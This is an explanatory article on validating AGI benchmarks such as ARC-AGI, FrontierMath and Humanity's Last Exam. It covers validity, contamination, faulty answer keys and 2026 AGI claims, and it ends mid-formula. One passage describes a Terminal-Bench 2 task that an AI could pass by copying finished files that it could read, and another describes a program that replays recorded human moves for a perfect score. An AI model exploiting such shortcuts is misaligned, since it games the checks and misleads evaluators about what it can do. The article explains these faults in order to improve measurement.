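# How benchmarks for general intelligence are validated

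## What a benchmark for general intelligence is, and what trusting its score requires

A benchmark for artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI systems and compare the results. Most benchmarks cover a single skill, such as translating sentences or repairing software. People cite scores from a smaller number of benchmarks as evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can learn and do the whole range of things people can. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind one family of these benchmarks, describes the first in that family as an "AGI yardstick". Researchers define general intelligence in different ways, and the definition affects which tasks belong in the test.

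Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item. An item's answer key is its reference answer or the program that checks responses to it.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text or images and returns text, and on its own it retains nothing between requests. To test one, someone has to write software, called the harness, that passes it the test items, stores whatever it should remember, runs any tools it may use and collects its answers. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness also controls how planning is organised and how many times the model is called, and that the benchmark leaves these choices open.

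Benchmark makers also divide their items by who may see them. Anyone can download a public set, while a private set stays hidden from nearly everyone. Semi-private sets exist because most commercial models run only on computers their owners control, so a tester must send the items to an outside company. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC Prize added a 100-item semi-private set in mid-2024. In its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to retain the items, but concedes that some may still leak over time. It keeps the private set for a competition whose entries run without internet access. The ARC scores of well-known commercial models therefore come from semi-private items.

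### The benchmarks that recur

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Each task has its own rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge.

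*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) includes a simplified task made up for illustration. Two demonstrations each pair a "before" grid with an "after" grid. In the "before" grids, a blue shape encloses some empty cells, and there are unrelated cells elsewhere, such as a red one. In the "after" grids, the enclosed cells are yellow and the red cell is unchanged. The solver then gets a new grid, in which the blue shape has a different size and form, and must produce the complete "after" grid without being told the rule. A solver that inferred the rule "colour the middle of the grid yellow" might match both demonstrations and still fail on the new grid. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, although the official rules allow two attempts. People see the grids as pictures, but the task file stores each one as lists of whole numbers, with one number per colour.

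ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format and combines several rules in one task. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private items. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private items. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%.

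ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a handful of controls, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines a score based on how few actions a player takes compared with people playing the same game for the first time. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Leading models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026, and by December the best score under the foundation's standard harness was 81.2%. In the launch paper, the foundation describes the public games as materially easier than the withheld ones, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Anyone comparing a public score with a semi-private one needs to know which description is correct.

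FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of 338 original mathematics problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The 43 hardest problems form a separate tier. The model can run code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program that returns a number or other mathematical object. Only 12 problems are public. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

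*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a broad benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, gathered from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics and graduate degree holders. One question is about how many paired tendons a small paired bone in the hummingbird's tail supports. Others involve Biblical Hebrew syllables or abstract algebra. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, so the low scores at release, all below 14%, were partly by design. The 2,500 questions are public, and the organisers keep a further private set to check whether models have overfitted to the published ones.

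### From a result to a claim

Suppose a company announces that its model solved 102 of 120 withheld puzzles, or 85%, and is therefore close to general intelligence. This score supports the conclusion only if all of the following are true.

1. The answers were marked rightly. With coloured grids this is a cell-by-cell comparison. It is harder with Humanity's Last Exam, where a fraction and a decimal can be the same answer, and Phan and colleagues had another language model act as judge. If a judge of that sort accepted one wrong answer in twenty, a model with 250 right answers out of 2,500 would get credit for about 112 more, and a true 10% would appear as 14.5%.
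2. The items were sound, meaning that each question has a definite answer and the key contains it. Experts do not guarantee this: in June 2026 Epoch AI issued a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.
3. The system had not seen the items. The word for the opposite case is contamination, which covers exposure to the items themselves or to close relatives of them, when that exposure raises the score without raising the ability.
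4. The conditions were fair. A comparison between two models, or between a model and people, assumes that neither side had extra help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under one harness and 99.9% under another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows.
5. The result was not luck. On 120 puzzles, a model whose long-run success rate is 85% will typically land about three percentage points above or below that rate by chance alone.
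6. The tasks stand for general intelligence. A model might earn every point fairly and have shown only that it is good at coloured grids.

The conclusion requires all six conditions to hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Assuming independence is a simplification, since a test-maker who is careless about one condition is likely to be careless about others. But with or without independence, the chance that all six hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one holds.

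A benchmark score can fail to measure intelligence even when only one of the conditions for trusting it is broken. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this by releasing, alongside ARC-AGI-3, a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players. The scoring code counts those moves correctly, the games work as their designers intended, and the score isn't due to luck, since a second run would give 100% again. But even if the games are an excellent test of general intelligence, this score provides no evidence about intelligence, because the program contained the solutions before the test began. This is one reason the foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

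A break removes the support for a claim but does not show that the claim is false. A model that had seen the test might have done just as well without seeing it, but no one can tell from the score. Breaks can also lower a score. A faulty answer key marks correct answers wrong, and a poor harness can lose notes that the model needed. So a claim that AI cannot do something, if based on a low benchmark score, depends on most of the same conditions as a claim that it can.

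How much a fault matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. If two of the 120 puzzles have wrong answer keys, the score can be off by at most 1.7 points. An error of that size barely affects a comparison between 85% and 24%, but it could reverse one between 85% and 84%. A weak link between the tasks and general intelligence is a different kind of fault, because adjusting the score by a few points can't fix it. Phan and colleagues wrote at the outset that high accuracy on their exam would not alone suggest AGI. ARC Prize took a similar view of its own test after GPT-6 Astra's result, noting that the games have a narrow format and fixed goals.

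### Validity, reliability and verification

People who defend a score often call it "validated", which can mean several things.

Validity is the degree to which a score means what its users say it means. The property a test is supposed to measure is called the construct, which here is general intelligence or some component of it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that property. Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted. The same result on Humanity's Last Exam can be good evidence of expert knowledge on questions with short, checkable answers but poor evidence of an ability to do research.

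Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same score. Running the same items again shows how much the model's answers vary between attempts, since language models usually involve some randomness. Running new items of the same kind shows how much the score depended on which questions were in the test. Phan and colleagues saw the first kind of variation in their exam. They had kept only questions that leading models failed, yet models got some right when the finished exam was run. They attribute this to noise and warn against treating small score changes near zero as progress.

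A score is verified when the benchmark's own testers, or another party independent of the system's developer, ran the test under published rules. ARC Prize keeps a Verified Leaderboard for these scores and a separate Community Leaderboard, where entries get a light review but, by default, no check of the score. Verification guards against mistakes and wishful reporting by the developer, but it does not give a score the other two properties. ARC Prize's verified scores come from a single run, so the label by itself doesn't show how much a second run might differ.

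A score can be reliable and verified but still not valid. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 reasoning puzzles, each with four possible answers, and presents them as a test of general intelligence. Its model scores 92 on three successive runs, and an independent institute gets the same score running the model on its own equipment. But the puzzle-writers took more care over the correct answers than the wrong ones, so the correct answer is the longest in 92 of the puzzles, and the model always picks the longest answer. Anyone who reran the test would get 92 again. To find the fault, someone would have to change the puzzles, for instance by trimming all four answers to the same length, and the score would then fall to about 25, the same as guessing.

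## Construct validity: does the test measure general intelligence?

One discovery like the longest-answer clue is enough to discredit a test. Supporting a test takes more work, because nobody can measure general intelligence directly, as they could a person's height, and check the score against it. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as openness to experience, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. Evidence for construct validity comes in four main forms:

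- Coverage, or content validity. The tasks include every important part of the construct. A test made up entirely of algebra can't support a claim about mathematics as a whole.
- Agreement with related tests, or convergent validity. Systems that do well on the test also do well on other tests of the same thing.
- Separation from unrelated tests, or discriminant validity. Scores on the test follow those on related tests more closely than those on unrelated ones.
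- Prediction, or predictive validity. The score forecasts how well a system will do at things outside the test.

Suppose 50 language models take two mathematics tests and a history quiz. The correlation between two tests is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely their scores rise and fall together. If the mathematics tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.3 with the history quiz, they probably both measure something specific to mathematics. If every pair correlates at 0.8, the tests may only be measuring how good each model is at taking tests. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this second result would give no grounds for treating mathematical reasoning as a separate ability.

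Discriminant validity, the requirement that a test not correlate strongly with measures of different traits, is harder to define for general intelligence because a good measure of it should correlate with almost any test of thinking. The useful comparisons are with things that could raise scores without being intelligence, such as practice with the format or model size.

### What benchmark papers report

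In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark makers supply this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published no later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining papers by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

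For each paper, one reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories. The team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate even though they are reported with decimals.

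Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data was the only source of questions for 12.3%. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

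Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the thing being measured, and say which aspects of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure that and nothing else. If answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back.
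6. Compare models using statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the intended ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, explaining each step from the definition to the final claim.

The reviewers apply these to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that its creators described as useful for probing informal reasoning. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that difficulties arise when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Inferring general intelligence from a set of puzzles or exam questions is a much bigger step.

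The review doesn't cover the benchmarks that feature most in debates about AGI. ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam all appeared after its cut-off, and it excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. Its percentages describe common practice in the field, so each of these benchmarks needs its own assessment.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills within a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how different the new situations are from those it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

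Skill alone is poor evidence of general intelligence. A program that has played ten million games of chess will beat a person who has played ten, but the person may have learned far more from each game. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" performance on any task with unlimited prior knowledge or practice. To prevent this, the ARC puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

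*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it.

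Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each ability, using private items that a third party has audited. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each ability, which produces a profile of ten values. The researchers think nobody can yet carry out the protocol in full, because existing benchmarks are insufficient. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) describes the large gaps they found in the coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the contest Google DeepMind announced to help fill them.

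*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of their mental abilities. Its list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score": general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The paper scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%, with both at zero on long-term memory storage.

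The definitions lead to different views of what failure looks like, both for a system and for a test.

| Definition | A system falls short if | A test is unsuitable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet: efficient acquisition of skills | it needs far more prior knowledge or practice than a person to reach the same skill | developers can prepare for the specific tasks, or the tasks depend on learned knowledge such as language |
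| Burnell and colleagues: ten abilities compared with a human sample | it scores below the human median on any of the ten | the items are public, share a single format, or fail to isolate the intended ability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | its total is under 100% | people treat one fixed dataset as the whole task, or a system can pass by using one ability to cover for the lack of another |

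The same score can therefore mean different things under different definitions of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth ten points out of a hundred. A perfect ARC result would add fewer than ten, because that domain also includes deduction and working out what other people think. Burnell and colleagues list Humanity's Last Exam as a useful benchmark for problem solving, but it would be a poor test of intelligence on Chollet's definition, since almost every question requires learned knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues test knowledge that most well-educated people have come across, which excludes most questions on specialist topics such as hummingbird tendons.

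Critics have objected to the definitions themselves. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sees it as a strength of the psychometric definition that psychologists fixed its ten domains beforehand, which prevents anyone from quietly narrowing it to the domains where a system excels. But it also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions within them. A system could have been trained on familiar examples from all ten.

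Adding up the domain scores can also hide a severe weakness. GPT-5's 57% is the sum of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. A system with full marks in every other domain but zero for memory storage would score 90%, yet Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, because a severe weakness in one usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5 would score zero because one of its domain scores is zero.

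### From a high score to general intelligence

Anyone who concludes from a benchmark score that a system has general intelligence relies on something like this argument:

1. General intelligence has a clear definition.
2. The benchmark's tasks call on general intelligence, as people ordinarily solve them.
3. No system could score highly on the tasks without it.
4. A system that succeeds on the tasks will also succeed at other things that require general intelligence.

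Experts don't agree on a definition of general intelligence, but a benchmark can still use a clear one. Someone has to state it before seeing the results, in enough detail for others to check whether the tasks fit it. Chollet, for example, wrote that many definitions could be valid and offered his own as a useful guide for research. A high score supports a claim about general intelligence only in the sense the benchmark uses, and people who hear the claim may have another sense in mind.

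The tasks in a benchmark meant to test general intelligence may draw on only a small part of it, as the ARC puzzles do if Hendrycks and colleagues are right. They may also draw on a different ability. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which measures the ability to search if the system can search the internet.

Chollet restricted the knowledge needed to solve ARC's puzzles. He also argued that a narrow-looking test might measure something broad, because people's results on similar intelligence tests predict their success across many kinds of mental work. But in the same paper he conceded that scientists haven't settled exactly what knowledge people are born with, and that the puzzles might not capture it correctly.

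Even if people need general intelligence for a task, a machine might not. A person multiplying two six-digit numbers in their head has to concentrate and keep track of intermediate results, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer without any such mental effort. In 2019, Chollet warned that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts". He planned public competitions partly to find these vulnerabilities, and expected any shortcut to turn up quickly.

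### Very small networks on the ARC puzzles

One way to check whether high scores require general intelligence is to test a system that obviously lacks it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) provides a candidate, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), less than 0.01% as many as the large language models the paper compares it with. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model of the time, scored 4.9%.

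The network keeps a draft answer and a set of internal numbers that work like rough notes. It revises the notes several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the notes to revise the draft, for up to 16 rounds. It only takes in and produces grids, so it can't read a sentence or answer a question about history, and it would not meet any of the three definitions.

An even smaller network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, according to ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's competition. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameter values and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone.

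In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) investigated where the Tiny Recursive Model's score comes from. In their test, the version that ARC Prize had used for verification scored 40% on 400 public puzzles.

That figure depends on the standard procedure of making 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, by swapping colours or rotating or shifting the grids, and picking the most common answer. With one attempt at the original puzzle, accuracy was 29.25%. The repeated revision that gives the model its name added little. In that experiment, accuracy rose from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% after the last.

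Each puzzle has an identifying code, and during training the network learns a set of numbers to go with it. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the network the same grids with a blank or wrong code, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the network uses the code to retrieve a procedure specific to that puzzle, but they did not look inside the network to confirm this. They also say this isn't ordinary cheating, because the codes for the evaluation puzzles don't overlap with those for the training puzzles. Still, the network has to train for an unfamiliar puzzle before it can solve it. McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) found that adapting a trained network to new puzzles in competition seemed to require changing both the codes' numbers and the rest of the network.

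Defenders of ARC have good replies. On Chollet's definition, learning a rule from about three examples is part of what the test should reward, and ARC Prize itself called CompressARC's results impressive for so small a network. These networks may have a little of the ability ARC is meant to measure, within a very narrow range. But their designers supplied a good deal of knowledge about the test. Someone who makes training copies by swapping colours and rotating grids already knows that such changes usually leave an ARC rule intact. In Chollet's terms, that is prior knowledge, and it accounts for some of the score.

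Another reply is that 45% isn't a very high score. This approach has been much less successful on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) improved on the published ARC-AGI-1 result by 5.4 percentage points, but on the ARC-AGI-2 result by only 0.5.

A system can score at least 45% on ARC-AGI-1 without general intelligence, so a score in that range can't support a claim of general intelligence. Tiny networks score low on ARC-AGI-2, but another method might still get close to 100% on the later versions without general intelligence.

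The same research also shows how easily people can misjudge why a model scores well. The Tiny Recursive Model grew out of an earlier network whose designers credited its success to fast and slow processes modelled on the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an independent analysis by ARC Prize in which these processes raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39%. Repeated correction during training raised it much more, from 19% to 39%.

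### Does success carry over to other tasks?

In his original paper, Chollet listed as one of ARC's weaknesses that nobody had established its validity, meaning its power to predict performance on other activities. His argument from human intelligence tests doesn't establish ARC's validity, because a machine can be good at abstract puzzles without having the many other abilities that tend to accompany that skill in people. Chollet compared his hopes for ARC with those of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who had hoped in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to progress on broad mental abilities.

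There is some evidence that ARC results predict performance on other tasks. ARC Prize says that results on the puzzles showed when "reasoning" models arrived in 2024, and models of this type excelled at olympiad mathematics and competitive programming in 2025. But ARC Prize also observed that these models reasoned well mainly in areas where they had plenty of knowledge and a computer could check the answer. Mathematics and programming are both such areas, so success in them reveals little about areas that lack these features.

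Chollet proposed a more direct check. Developers would train a system on one video game, and an independent examiner would then measure how much practice it needed to master related games that the developers had never seen. The ten-ability framework needs a similar check. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons why each ability should matter in practice, but acknowledge that researchers haven't yet shown that it does.

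### Statistical tests across many benchmarks

Researchers can also look for convergent and discriminant validity in the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The usual tool is a factor model, which attempts to explain a large number of scores by a small number of underlying abilities, or factors. In its simplest form it is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is the list of its underlying abilities, and e is error. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each ability affects each benchmark. Suppose a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 on the first ability and 0.1 on the second. A model that is one unit above average on the first ability and average on the second should then score 0.9 units above average on the test. Tests of the same ability should have high loadings on it, and an unrelated test should have a low one.

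Among the earlier attempts Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac applied this method to 591 language models in 2024. They expected to find abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The model they settled on had a single general factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability" and which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. This result is a problem for the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which borrows its categories from the same theory of human abilities. It doesn't refute the definition, because a list of what an educated adult can do may be a reasonable target even if abilities group differently in machines.

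Kearns then ran a larger study of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard factor model again produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns thinks this factor is largely a proxy for model size, because larger models do better at almost everything and size explained about 47% of the variation in models' scores on the factor.

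Kearns proposes a model that explicitly includes size and uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. In this model, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

The results leave room for doubt. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without model size, and it gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve, more than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the general factor. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of a similar size, those that did well on one task still tended to do well on others. When Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, the new statistical model predicted 12 of them more accurately than an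 earlier method did, but the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant.

If every such study found a general factor, that would show that models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. This would help predict scores and would be evidence against treating each benchmark as a measure of a separate skill. It would not identify the cause, which could be a common ability, model size, or more training on material that resembles tests.

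Finding a general factor in benchmark scores would not show that any model is generally intelligent, because factor models describe differences between systems, not how capable they are. If three models scored 2%, 4% and 6% on every one of ten tests, their scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the variation, even though all three models failed at nearly everything. If every model scored 100% on every test, there would be no variation and therefore no factor to find, however intelligent the models were.

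### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published within days, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. An argument from a test score to general intelligence has to start with a definition, so nobody can check the other steps until someone supplies one.

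AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to recent benchmarks. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It also found large gaps in the evidence, because nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests. For the imitation game, it relied on results from earlier GPT models instead.

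One proposal on the list does set a threshold in advance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage named ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus later referred to these criteria when he replied to Huang.

The existing results are strong and cover a wide range. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Good results on several kinds of task are better evidence than one good result. AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra formalised and verified the proof, but a more capable internal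 model had produced the solution.

The case looks uneven across the three definitions and is strongest on Chollet's. In the more favourable of its two test set-ups, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This is direct evidence of quick learning, though only within one type of game. Before the launch, the foundation had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Under the Google DeepMind definition, a claim of AGI would need scores for ten abilities compared with a human sample, and the evidence included no such profile. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a crucial question would be whether Astra can store new long-term memories, which had been GPT-5's worst domain. None of the benchmark scores in AGI Society's summary comes from a dedicated test of this ability.

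ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's 135 games are a small sample of human skills.

But the foundation's position has a weak point. In December 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The topics that ARC Prize named in September for its next benchmarks include open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, and neither is easy for ordinary people. If test-makers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, Chollet's criterion would support Huang and Brockman. Nobody has yet shown that such tasks have run out, and a single new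 game that most people can learn and Astra can't would count against them.

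## Question quality: are the tasks and answer keys correct?

A benchmark can fit its definition of intelligence and still contain questions with no correct answer or with the wrong answer in the key. These errors are hard to notice in an expert-level test because few people can check the answers. A question with a wrong key also often looks very hard, because every model fails it.

### Kinds of fault

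The common faults in an item are:

- Wrong key. The question has one right answer and the key contains a different one, so a solver who reasons correctly loses the point.
- Missing assumption. The question leaves out something that solvers need to settle the answer. People who fill the gap differently get different answers, and the key accepts only one of them.
- More than one right answer. The question is complete, but the key lists only some of the answers that satisfy it. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the key has only 23, a solver who answers 29 loses the point.
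- Guessable answer. A solver can reach the answer in the key without doing the intended work. This fault raises scores.
- Unsolvable task. The conditions contradict each other, or the solver lacks something essential, such as a file. No response deserves the point.

A missing assumption can be as small as a choice of convention. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One problem asked for the lowest energy of a small honeycomb of interacting spins, which are particles that behave like tiny magnets. Physicists have two standard ways of writing such spins in an equation, and the problem didn't say which to use. The resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The auditors fixed the problem by writing out the equation.

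Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a task from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs that an AI carries out by typing commands on a computer. The AI has to recover lost changes to a website from the project's history. It could have passed by copying the finished files from a folder it could read, because the tests checked only the files' contents. In another task, the reference solution broke the task's instructions by accepting some malformed internet addresses. This error didn't affect any scores, because none of the tests included such an address.

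Test-makers also need to check claims that a task is unsolvable. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 physics problems, and the model wrongly called two of them impossible when it had no web access.

Test-makers can correct a wrong answer key, and they can supply a missing assumption by adding a sentence to the question. They usually have to rewrite a guessable question and delete an unsolvable one. A marking program can also reject a correct answer to a sound question, which is a fault in the scoring.

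### How experts wrote and reviewed FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a more careful process than most benchmarks use, involving more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check. Other expert mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

Reviewers also checked that each answer had less than a 1% chance of being guessed without doing the mathematics, which is why most answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. If every problem met this rule, guessing alone would on average get fewer than four of the current 338 problems right. A contributor to the benchmark thinks the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are (*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*).

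The organisers then ordered second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

The error rate found by a second review may be far too low, because reviewers count only the faults they notice. If 40% of problems were faulty and reviewers noticed one fault in eight, they would report an error rate of 5%. Reviewers who read the author's solution can easily repeat its mistakes. A blind review, in which the reviewer solves the problem without seeing the key, is a stronger check, but it is expensive when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

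### The 2026 audit of FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review, followed by new scores on a corrected set.

By the time version 2 came out on 12 June, the share of problems with errors had risen to 42%. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the number of problems corrected and removed, and the size of the old set can be calculated from these figures.

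| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The two published estimates count different things. The May estimate covers problems in which the AI-assisted review flagged a fatal error, while the June figure covers every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed. The extra problems may have had less serious faults, or faults that the AI-assisted review missed. The changelog doesn't sort them by kind.

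Sampling error can't explain the gap between 1 in 20 and 42%. If 42% of the whole set were faulty, even a sample of only 20 problems would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of including at most one faulty problem. Either the earlier reviewers overlooked most of the faults, the 2026 audit applied a stricter standard, the problems added after 2024 were worse, or some combination of these is true.

Epoch AI now lists results for version 2 separately and labels the first version "old", but the changelog doesn't record how much each model's score or rank changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records an earlier correction of two problems, which gives some idea of how corrections affect rankings. The tier had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Five models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, had answered one of the two problems correctly.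 The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, which left lower-scoring models no chance to gain the point. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

### What an error rate does to a score

Suppose a share e of the items have faulty keys. A model answers a share p of the sound items correctly, and on a share m of the faulty items its answer happens to match the key. Its score s is then

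s = (1 − e)p + em

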